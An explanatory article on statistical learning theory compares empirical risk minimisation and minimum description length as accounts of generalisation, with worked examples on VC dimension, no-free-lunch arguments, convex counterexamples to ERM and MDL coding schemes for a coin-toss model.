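# Minimum description length and empirical risk minimisation as explanations of generalisation from little data

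## What does it mean to generalise from little data?

A learned rule generalises if it succeeds on data that was not used to learn it. A spam filter trained on ten thousand labelled emails is useful only if it also sorts new emails correctly. Two principles offer explanations of when to expect this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), whose theory Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, selects a rule with the smallest average error on the available data from a set of candidate rules. According to the theory, that error is a fair guide to future error if the set of candidates is limited. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the rule that gives the shortest description of the data, including the bits needed to write down the rule itself. On this view, a rule that compresses the data can be expected to generalise however many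 parameters it has.

Minimum description length and empirical risk minimisation are both older than today's neural networks, which often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples yet still predict well. Researchers disagree about whether either principle explains why.

### Samples, hypotheses and risk

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the example of a conservation project that wants to count the seabass passing an underwater camera. Software reduces each picture to two numbers between 0 and 1, the size of the main object and the brightness. A person then labels m of the pictures, 1 for seabass and 0 for anything else. These labelled pictures are the sample.

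A hypothesis, h, is a rule that labels every possible picture, including those the camera has not yet taken. "Label 1 if size is above 0.4 and brightness below 0.7" is a hypothesis, and so is a neural network with all its weights fixed. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of hypotheses a learner may choose from.

A loss function puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. For labels the usual choice is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. For quantities such as weight or price it is often the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The empirical risk of h is its average loss on the sample:

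L_S(h) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example m) / m

When the loss counts mistakes, the empirical risk, L_S(h), is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong, also called training error. The true risk, L(h), is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L_S(h). Suppose a rule mislabels 4 of 200 training pictures and would mislabel 15% of all future ones. Its empirical risk is 2%, its true risk is 15% and its gap is 13 percentage points. The learner can compute only the 2% from the training data, but it can estimate the 15% using a test set of labelled pictures kept out of training.

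"The same source" is a strong assumption. Learning theory normally supposes that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution (the examples are "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed). Without this assumption, true risk has no clear meaning. The assumption allows for noise, so two pictures with the same size and brightness may have different labels. Twenty frames of the same fish would violate independence, and moving the camera to a murkier river would change the distribution. Sterkenburg describes the assumption as a kind of "uniformity of nature" postulate and notes that statisticians disagree about how often it is realistic.

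Even a randomly drawn sample can be unrepresentative. If 30% of pictures show a seabass, ten pictures drawn independently will include none about 3% of the time. This is why guarantees in learning theory hold "with high probability" rather than with certainty.

### Overfitting, underfitting and interpolation

A hypothesis tends to do worse on new data than on the sample because the learner chose it for doing well on that sample. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) illustrates the problem with points scattered around a curve. A straight line misses the pattern and has a large error even on the points it was fitted to, which is called underfitting. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes exactly through all of them. It follows the random scatter as well as the pattern, and typically does very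 badly on a second set of points from the same source, which is called overfitting. In this example, the sensible compromise is a third-degree polynomial, which has a small error on the sample.

Success requires both a low empirical risk and a small gap. A rule that is wrong on 40% of the training examples and 40% of new ones has no gap but is still nearly useless.

Interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, including its noise. Many statisticians long treated it as a symptom of overfitting, but some modern networks interpolate and still predict well. The literature often calls this "benign overfitting". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies bad predictions on new data.

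### Why the data never settle the answer

A learner can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. A look-up table, for example, stores every training example, repeats the stored label when the same input comes up again, and answers 0 to everything else. Its empirical risk on noiseless data is zero, but it has learned nothing about new inputs. A counting argument shows that no algorithm can learn more about new inputs from the examples alone.

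Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a noiseless sample gives the outputs for m different inputs. A function is a list of n outputs, one for each input, so there are k^n functions. The sample fixes m entries of the list and leaves the other n − m free, so k^(n−m) functions are consistent with it. For any unseen input and any output, k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign that output to that input, because fixing one more entry leaves n − m − 1 free. This number is the same for every output, so the consistent functions split evenly among the k possible outputs at every unseen input. Results of this kind are called "no-free-lunch" theorems.

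Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example with breakfast oats. Bowls differ in three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight kinds, each either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four possible labellings of the other two. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, both predictions are right under one labelling, exactly one is right under two labellings, and neither is right under the remaining one.

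Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a larger example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function f maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. The task is to find f(0), given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. These three values are consistent with 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible answers agrees with exactly 19^15 of those functions, about 15 quintillion.

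Most people would guess f(x) = x, and hence f(0) = 0. But consider the cubic

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

calculated modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so g fits the data equally well. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, and so g predicts 9.

One objection to g is that cubics are too flexible. There are 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three modulo 19, enough to fit any three values. Exactly 19 of them pass through the three known points, one for each possible value of f(0), so a perfect fit from this class is not evidence for anything. There are only 361 straight lines ax + b, and they can match only one in 19 of the possible triples, so the fit could easily have failed.

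But g also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This class too can match only one triple in 19, and g is its only member that fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that choosing this class feels like cheating, because they built it from g after seeing the three points. The objection is reasonable, since the usual guarantees require a class fixed before the data arrive, but it doesn't settle which class to fix. If the truth is f(x) = x, straight lines succeed and the rival class underfits most samples. If the truth is g, the rival class succeeds and straight lines underfit most samples. A rule such as "prefer a low degree" doesn't solve this in general. For example, the step function that equals 0 up to x = 9 and 10 from there on is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

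Holding back some data for testing does not make any value more likely at the remaining inputs. If we draw functions at random from those that fit the three points, test each on a few further points and keep the first that passes, the function we keep is still a random draw from all those that fit both the training and test points. On any other input, it is right with probability 1/19. Similarly, a Bayesian who starts with equal belief in all functions still assigns probability 1/19 to each value of f(0) after the three observations.

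### How much the counting argument proves

David Wolpert, who published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and under that weighting the seen examples carry no information about the unseen ones. Adopting it therefore means assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Wolpert held that users of an algorithm must show that it suits the world, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights.

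The count covers only errors on unseen inputs, whereas true risk also includes inputs that come up again. If all eight kinds of oats are equally common, the look-up table is right about the six it has stored, and its true risk, averaged over the four remaining labellings, is 1/8. The difference matters little for photographs or sentences, which seldom repeat exactly. A standard version of the theorem also covers true risk. If the sample size is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every algorithm there is a situation in which its expected true risk is at least 1/4, while some other algorithm makes no mistakes.

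A weaker claim still holds without averaging: no algorithm that works from data alone succeeds on every problem where some algorithm could. Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past experience cannot be the ultimate source of this bias, because the same counting argument applies to learning from earlier problems.

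### Codes as preferences

Excluding hypotheses from the class is an all-or-nothing bias. A graded bias gives every hypothesis a weight before the data are seen, and these weights are called a prior. In information theory, a prior can also be expressed as code lengths.

A code assigns each hypothesis a string of binary digits. It is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where one ends. Not all codewords in such a code can be short. Kraft's inequality says that if the lengths are l₁, l₂ and so on, then

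2^−l₁ + 2^−l₂ + … ≤ 1.

The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) prove this with intervals. A codeword can be read as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The codeword 0 then covers everything from 0 to 1/2, and 10 covers 1/2 to 3/4. In general, a codeword of length l covers an interval of width 2^−l. Two intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free code rules out, so the intervals are separate and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can lay the intervals end to end, widest first, and read off a codeword from each.

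A codeword of |h| bits gives a weight of 2^−|h|, and a weight P(h) gives a codeword of −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that code lengths and probability weights are interchangeable up to rounding to whole bits.

With four hypotheses, the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11 are each 2 bits long and correspond to equal weights of 1/4. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 correspond to weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Switching from the first code to the second shortens one codeword and lengthens two.

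Short descriptions are just as scarce when the code describes data instead of hypotheses. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−20) descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter. So, as Grünwald points out, a given code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing the results of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. Compressing data that much is strong evidence of a pattern, provided that the code was fixed beforehand, because a code devised afterwards can abbreviate the observed string to "1".

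In the example with 19 values, a code might use one bit to specify "line" or "cubic" and about 4.25 bits for each coefficient. Then f(x) = x takes about 9.5 bits and g about 18, which gives the line 361 times the weight of g. Another code, equally valid mathematically, could give g the shorter description. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity under some code.

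### Two answers, and two kinds of "little"

ERM theory addresses the counting argument by limiting the hypothesis class, either in size or in VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. MDL allows a class of any size and favours hypotheses that give short descriptions of the data. "Little data" can mean few examples relative to the number of parameters, as when a network with billions of weights trains on millions of pictures, or few examples in absolute terms, as with the three known values of f.

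## When is it enough to pick the model that fits the training data best?

Picking the best fit is enough if there are only two labels and the sample is large relative to the flexibility of the hypothesis class. In other kinds of learning problem, the best fit can fail even though a different method succeeds. The two-label guarantee is easiest to follow for a finite class. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) builds it from a statement about a single hypothesis.

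### From one hypothesis to a finite class

Suppose someone writes down a rule for recognising seabass before seeing any labelled pictures, and then checks it on m of them. The empirical risk L_S(h) is then an average of m independent losses, each 0 or 1, whose expected value is the true risk L(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how far apart the two risks are likely to be:

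probability that |L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).

For 200 pictures and a difference of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1), this is 2e^(−4), or about 3.7%. The same calculation justifies using a test set, because the test pictures played no part in choosing the rule.

The inequality does not cover a rule that a learner chose because it did well on these same pictures. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is 62%, although the chance for any particular person is below 0.1%. Similarly, the hypothesis that performs best among many may have done so by luck.

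The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains |H| hypotheses, then

probability that some h in H has |L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε is at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²).

Let δ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept, such as 5%. The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²),

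where ln is the natural logarithm. With a sample of this size, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class has a gap of at most ε, in either direction. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every choice of ε and δ, some sample size achieves this whatever distribution the examples come from.

The consequence for ERM takes one more line. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM selects, and h* the hypothesis in the class with the lowest true risk. If all the gaps are at most ε, then

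L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because each hypothesis's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk. The middle step holds because no hypothesis in the class has a lower empirical risk than ĥ. So ERM finds a hypothesis whose true risk is within 2ε of the best in the class, however it breaks ties.

### How many examples does this take?

Fewer examples are enough if some hypothesis in the class is perfect, meaning that its true risk is zero. ERM then always finds a hypothesis with no training errors, and the only danger is that a bad hypothesis also fits perfectly by luck. A hypothesis with a true risk above ε gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the probability that any bad hypothesis in the class survives is at most |H|e^(−εm),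 and this is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

Twenty bits can distinguish up to 2^20 hypotheses, about a million. For a class of that size, the two formulas give the following sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| ε | Examples for a true risk of at most ε, if some hypothesis is perfect and ERM picks a perfect fit | Examples for every gap to be at most ε, with no perfect hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
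| 10% | 169 | 878 |
| 5% | 338 | 3,511 |
| 1% | 1,686 | 87,760 |

The columns differ because one mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis when a perfect one exists. When none exists, the learner has to compare error rates, and the random fluctuation in an error rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The 878 examples keep every gap below 10 points, but this only puts ERM within 20 points of the best hypothesis. Getting within 10 points takes 3,511 examples.

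The number of training examples needed depends much less on the size of the class than on the accuracy required, because it grows only with the logarithm of the size. At ε = 10%, doubling the number of hypotheses adds about 7 examples if one of them is perfect, and about 35 if none is.

These guarantees hold for every distribution, provided the examples are independent and come from a single source, the class is fixed before the data arrive, and the loss has a limited range. If the loss runs from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the sample size in the right-hand column grows by a factor of (b − a)².

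Sterkenburg separates two benefits of uniform convergence. ERM is reliable, because it probably finds a nearly optimal member of the class, and "what you see is what you get", so the user can tell from the training errors when the class is poor. Suppose that, with 878 examples, every hypothesis has a training error within 10 points of its true risk, and the best training error is 30%. Then no hypothesis in the class has a true risk below 20%, and the user should look for another class. The theory controls only how far the learner's true risk exceeds the lowest true risk in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this excess the estimation error, and the lowest true risk itself the approximation error.

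The 95% describes the sampling procedure before the data arrive. It does not directly give the probability that a particular hypothesis, already selected and with a known training error, has a low true risk. Sterkenburg notes that inferring this probability takes a further step of statistical reasoning.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The formulas give no useful bound for an infinite class, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. One example is the class of thresholds on a line, which label a number 1 if it lies below some value a and 0 otherwise. Suppose one threshold labels every input correctly, and take a slice on each side of it that contains 10% of the probability. If at least one training example falls in each slice, any threshold that fits the data lies within the slices and mislabels at most 10% of inputs. The probability that m independent examples all miss a given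 slice is 0.9^m, so the probability that at least one of the two slices is empty is at most 2 × 0.9^m. This is below 5% when m is 37, so 37 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

Whether picking the best-fitting model is enough depends on how many different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives the left point 0 and the right point 1.

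| Hypothesis class | Parameters | VC dimension | A labelling beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Intervals on a line (1 inside, 0 outside) | 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | 4 | 1 for the four outermost points, 0 for a fifth |
| Sine waves, sin(θx) | 1 | infinite | none, for suitably placed points |

The rectangle entry has a short proof. Any five points in a plane include one that is furthest left, one furthest right, one highest and one lowest. A rectangle that contains these also contains every remaining point, so it cannot label any of the remaining points 0. The seabass rule "size above 0.4 and brightness below 0.7" is a rectangle of this kind.

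A finite class H can shatter d points only if it has at least 2^d members, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. It can be far smaller, as with a class of a million thresholds, which has a VC dimension of 1.

### Why VC dimension decides the matter

If a class shatters a set of 2m points, the no-free-lunch argument applies within the class to any learner that sees only m examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in the class has zero true risk, but the algorithm has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so every algorithm can fail in this way no matter how many examples it sees.

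A finite VC dimension removes the problem because of a result known as Sauer's lemma. If the VC dimension is d, the number of labellings that the class can produce on m points is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Up to m = d this sum equals 2^m, but beyond that it grows only like m^d. On 1,000 points, a class with a VC dimension of 4 produces at most about 42 billion labellings. There are about 10^301 possible ones.

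The proof then applies the union bound to labellings instead of hypotheses. Two hypotheses may agree on the whole sample and still have different true risks, so the proof introduces a second sample of m examples from the same source and compares the errors on the two samples. Only the labellings of these 2m points now matter. Because all the examples come from the same source, swapping an example in one sample with its counterpart in the other changes no probabilities. For any fixed labelling, the difference between the two error rates therefore behaves like an average of random plus and minus signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it is large. The union bound extends this to every labelling that the class can produce.

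Together these arguments give the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For binary classification, the following conditions are equivalent:

- the class has a finite VC dimension;
- it has the uniform convergence property;
- every version of ERM learns it;
- some algorithm learns it.

Here, a method learns a class if, with probability 1 − δ, it finds a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class, using a sample size that does not depend on the data distribution. By this definition, if ERM cannot learn a class, no other method can.

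The theorem's quantitative form gives the necessary sample size. This is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² without a perfect hypothesis and d/ε with one, where d is the VC dimension. In the second case, the upper bound for ERM has an additional factor of ln(1/ε). These formulas leave out constants, so they show how the sample size grows but not its exact value.

### Why counting parameters does not measure capacity

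In the first three rows of the table, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. This does not hold for the sine family, whose hypotheses have only one parameter, θ, and label x as 1 if sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise.

Two points have four possible labellings: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). To shatter the points, we write each as a binary fraction whose digits give its labels in this order, with 0 for label 1 and 1 for label 0, followed by a final 1. The points are 0.00111 and 0.01011 in binary, or 7/32 and 11/32. Setting θ to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π produces the four labellings in that order. For example, θ = 4π gives sin(0.875π), which is positive, and sin(1.375π), which is negative, so the labels are 1 and 0.

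Each doubling of θ shifts the binary digits one place to the left, and the sign of the sine depends on the digit that has just moved past the binary point. The same method works for any number of points, with one digit for each labelling. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, and no algorithm can learn it in the sense of the fundamental theorem.

This requires a parameter of unlimited precision. If a computer stores θ in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 hypotheses and the VC dimension is at most 64. Capacity can also be much lower than the parameter count. For example, threshold classifiers still have a VC dimension of 1 when the threshold is written as the sum of a million adjustable numbers.

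### Convex problems in which the best fit fails

The equivalence between learning and ERM does not hold outside classification and standard regression. An important case is stochastic convex optimisation, where a hypothesis is a point in d-dimensional space at most 1 unit from the origin. The loss on each example is a convex function of that point, so it has no separate valleys, and its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. Many methods for fitting linear models have this form.

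Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, construct a problem of this kind that ERM cannot solve. In each example, every coordinate is independently on or off with equal probability. The loss of a hypothesis is its distance from the origin, counting only the coordinates that are on. The origin is the best hypothesis because its loss is always zero. But with ten examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63% chance that at least one coordinate is off in all ten. The hypothesis one unit from the origin along that coordinate then has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of 1/2.

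In this version the origin also has zero empirical risk, so a lucky choice among the best fits would succeed. With a small term added to the loss and infinitely many coordinates, the best fit is unique and has a true risk of at least 1/2 at every sample size, while the origin has a true risk of only 0.01.

The problem is still learnable by minimising the empirical risk plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the distance of h from the origin and λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the sample size m grows. The true risk then comes within about 1/√m of the best possible in any number of dimensions. The penalty makes the learner stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of its answer on any example. A training example is then nearly interchangeable with a new one, so the average training loss is close to the expected loss on new data.

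Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that uniform convergence cannot explain why the penalty works, even if the penalty is treated as restricting the hypothesis class to a smaller ball around the origin. In their example, uniform convergence fails even within a tiny ball, and no radius chosen in advance works for every distribution, because the best hypothesis may lie at the origin or at the edge of the original ball. They also show that, in general, a problem is learnable exactly when there is a stable rule whose empirical risk approaches the minimum as the sample grows.

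Their construction needs a number of dimensions that is exponential in the sample size. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that far fewer are enough, proving that some best fits can fail unless the sample grows in proportion to the dimension. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a nearly matching upper bound. Every best fit succeeds with a sample of order d/ε + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension and ε is the allowed excess error.

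These results left open whether a good choice among the best fits could avoid the failure in a moderate number of dimensions. Burla and Livni (2026) showed in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot always. For every sample size m, they construct a convex problem in only 6m dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, the best fit is unique and its true risk exceeds the optimum by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. The same excess risk holds for every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within roughly m^(−3/2) of the minimum.

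In their construction, some coordinates of the hypothesis record which examples are in the sample. Another term in the loss links this record to the remaining coordinates and pulls them towards a point with low loss on the examples in the sample and high loss on the others. There are 2m possible examples, so at least half of them are missing from the sample.

Methods that fit less closely still succeed. For every convex problem, the penalised method finds a hypothesis that generalises and whose empirical risk is within about 1/√m of the minimum. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 examples a fit within 0.01 of the minimum can generalise while every fit within 0.000001 fails. Burla and Livni do not determine what happens between these two values. They show that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the hypothesis in small steps to reduce the empirical risk, can overfit if it runs for long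 enough. Their theorem shows that convexity alone cannot explain why good fits generalise, but, as they point out, it concerns specially built problems and does not imply that ordinary convex problems behave this way.

### When the choice among perfect fits matters

With two labels, every version of ERM succeeds if any does. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) showed that with many labels, some hypothesis classes are learnable by one version of ERM but not by another.

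A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each hypothesis has a secret set of inputs. It labels every input in the set with a complete description of the set, and every other input "none". A cautious learner answers "none" everywhere until it sees a description, which gives it the whole rule. It needs about 30 examples for a true risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. A reckless learner that has seen only "none" guesses that the secret set consists of all the inputs it has not seen. This guess also fits the data perfectly, but if the secret set is empty, it is wrong on every new input.

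The number of possible labels is enormous in this example. According to *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, 2014), for some classes a poor version of ERM can need more examples than a better learner, by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, studies how many examples are needed to learn chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The learner sees complete sequences of steps and must reproduce new ones without a single error. Li assumes that some rule in the class generates every sequence exactly, and proves that the best learner then needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, regardless of how long the sequences are. Here d is a counterpart of VC dimension for problems with many labels, applied to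 the rule that picks each next step.

Picking at random among the models that fit the training data perfectly can be worse. Li constructs cases in which this random ERM needs more examples by a factor of about log₂ T, where T is the maximum length. For T = 1,024, the factor is 10, ignoring constants. In the simplest case, the true rule labels every item 0, while each rival rule labels one item 1 and the rest 0. Each type of training example is a list of half the items, and seeing it labelled entirely 0 eliminates half of the remaining rivals. If any type of list is missing from the sample, a random pick has at least a one-in-three chance of mislabelling that list. A learner that assumed "all 0" until it saw a 1 would avoid the problem. The proof uses lists of labelled items, a special case of the sequence problem, so it does not measure what happens in actual language models.

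Combining several fits can also be better than choosing one. In *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026) study how to predict numbers when some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. They count a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than a fixed amount. They train three perfect fits on separate samples and predict the median of the three answers, which can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong on the same input. To reach an error rate of ε, this method needs a sample of order d/ε, where d is a capacity measure suited to this problem. On some classes, any learner that outputs a single hypothesis from the class needs a sample larger by a factor of ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 for an error rate of 1%. But the paper also describes learnable classes on which every finite combination fails almost completely if its prediction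 stays within the range of the individual predictions.

### What the guarantee gives for a neural network

ERM is at its strongest in classification, which includes sorting images with neural networks. The finite-class formula applies directly to these networks because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this argument the "discretization trick".

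Take a network with one million weights of 16 bits each, trained on 50,000 images. It has at most 2^16,000,000 different settings, and each setting is one hypothesis. With 95% confidence, the formula gives a largest possible gap of

ε = √( ln(2 × 2^16,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 50,000) ) ≈ √(11,090,000 / 100,000) ≈ 10.5.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap between them can exceed 1, and the bound is vacuous. It would fall below 1 only with more than 5.5 million images, and to 10 percentage points only with about 555 million.

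Using a finer measure of capacity than the number of settings is unlikely to help much. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the capacity of a neural network also grows with the number of weights, and that the classes used in deep learning are so large that bounds of this type become vacuous. Some networks can even fit randomly assigned labels.

A network can generalise well even when its bound is vacuous. Uniform convergence has to hold for every hypothesis and every distribution, but a trained network is only one hypothesis, applied to one distribution. The calculation also treats all 2^16,000,000 settings alike, while prior-weighted bounds and structural risk minimisation give some hypotheses tighter guarantees than others.

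## How does minimum description length choose a model?

Minimum description length (MDL) chooses the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data using that model. A more flexible model usually fits the data better, so the data take fewer bits to describe, but the model itself takes more.

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and we want to choose between two models. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, the coin's bias is unknown, and its probability of heads, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1. In the MDL literature, "model" usually means a class of hypotheses. The fair-coin model contains a single hypothesis, and the unknown-bias model contains one for every value of θ.

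### Describing the data at hand

Rissanen's 1978 proposal was to look for regularities in the data at hand, since any regularity makes a shorter description possible. Unlike ERM theory, it does not assume that a fixed distribution generates the data. In a 1989 passage that Grünwald quotes, Rissanen calls deductions from an assumed distribution "entertaining but quite irrelevant" to the task of learning useful properties from the data. On this view, noise is whatever a given model leaves uncompressed, and a different model might still compress it. In 1968, Wallace and Boulton had published a related principle, minimum message length, which minimises the expected length of a message under a prior that expresses the user's beliefs.

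MDL uses probabilities to build codes. If a hypothesis h gives the data D a probability P(D|h), there is a code that describes D in −log₂ P(D|h) bits, and we can use this code without believing h. A curve gives the data a probability once we add normally distributed noise around it. The code length then rises in proportion to the squared error, so for a fixed noise level, the curve with the lowest empirical risk also gives the shortest description of the data. MDL differs from ERM because it also adds the number of bits needed to describe the model.

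Truth still matters for testing MDL under Rissanen's philosophy. If a hypothesis in the class generated the data, MDL should find it given enough examples, and Grünwald treats this as a sanity check. Showing that a short description also leads to good predictions requires a separate proof.

### The two-part code

The oldest version of MDL describes the hypothesis first and then the data with its help:

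L(D) = the smallest value, over all h, of L(h) − log₂ P(D|h),

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe h.

A sender and a receiver agree on a code before the coin is tossed. Under the fair coin, every sequence of 10 tosses has probability 2^−10 and takes 10 bits. Under the biased coin, the best fit is θ = 0.7, which gives the observed sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails a probability of 0.7^7 × 0.3^3, or about 0.0022. The sequence then takes only 8.8 bits, but the receiver cannot decode them without knowing θ. The sender could first state the number of heads, which determines θ. This number has 11 possible values, so it takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. The total is 12.3 bits, more than the 10 bits needed under the fair coin, so minimum description length chooses the fair coin.

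The weakness of this method is that L(h) depends on the choice of code. Grünwald explains that, for a wide range of models, any code that stays the same at every sample size eventually leads to the true hypothesis. With few examples, however, the choice of code can change the result.

Later versions of MDL compare codes by their regret, which is the number of bits a code uses beyond what the best-fitting hypothesis would have needed:

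regret = L(D) − [−log₂ P(D|ĥ)],

where ĥ is the hypothesis in the class that gives D the highest probability. The two-part code above has a regret of 3.5 bits. No code can have zero regret on every possible sequence, because the highest probabilities available for each sequence add up to more than 1, which Kraft's inequality forbids.

### The Bayesian mixture code

A mixture code averages over the hypotheses instead of naming one. With weights w(h) that add up to 1,

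L(D) = −log₂ [ w(h₁)P(D|h₁) + w(h₂)P(D|h₂) + … ].

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so a mixture never needs more bits than the two-part code with the same weights. For the biased coin, an integral over θ replaces the sum. With equal weight on every θ, the probability of the observed sequence is 1/1,320, which gives 10.4 bits, still slightly more than the fair coin needs.

### The normalised maximum likelihood code

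The mixture still requires a choice of weights. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov described in 1987 and Rissanen adopted in 1996, takes the highest probability that the class can give each sequence and divides by the sum of these values over all possible sequences:

P_NML(D) = P(D|ĥ) / S, where S is the sum.

There are 1,024 possible sequences of 10 tosses. The sequence of ten heads contributes 1 to the sum, because θ = 1 predicts it with certainty. Each of the 120 sequences with seven heads contributes 0.0022. The total is S = 4.66, and the code length for the observed sequence is

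−log₂ P(D|ĥ) + log₂ S = 8.8 + 2.2 = 11.0 bits.

NML's regret is log₂ S for every data sequence. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so any different code must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does. Its regret on that sequence is then higher than log₂ S. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

The term log₂ S measures how many sequences the class can fit well. Grünwald also interprets S as roughly the number of hypotheses that are distinguishable with a sample of this size. For a finite class of independent sources, log₂ S approaches log₂|H| as the sample grows, but it can be much smaller when there are too few examples to distinguish similar hypotheses.

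S is infinite for some classes, even simple ones such as normal distributions with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos handle this in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) with a "luckiness function" that favours some parameter values. Good results need only a small sample if the data match these values, and a larger one if they don't. Unlike a Bayesian prior, the function need not express a belief about which values are true.

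### The prequential code

A prequential code sends one outcome at a time, using a hypothesis fitted to the outcomes already sent. Its length is the sum of the costs of these predictions:

L(D) = −log₂ P(z₁) − log₂ P(z₂|z₁) − … − log₂ P(z_m|z₁, …, z_(m−1)),

where z₁ to z_m are the outcomes in order.

For the coin, we can predict each toss with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts, so that the probability of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If we used the frequency of heads so far instead, heads would have a probability of zero after two tails, and encoding a head on the third toss would take infinitely many bits. Under Laplace's rule, the first toss takes 1 bit. If it lands heads, the second toss takes 0.6 bits for a head and 1.6 for a tail. Any sequence with seven heads and three tails takes 10.4 bits in total, exactly as under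 the mixture with equal weights.

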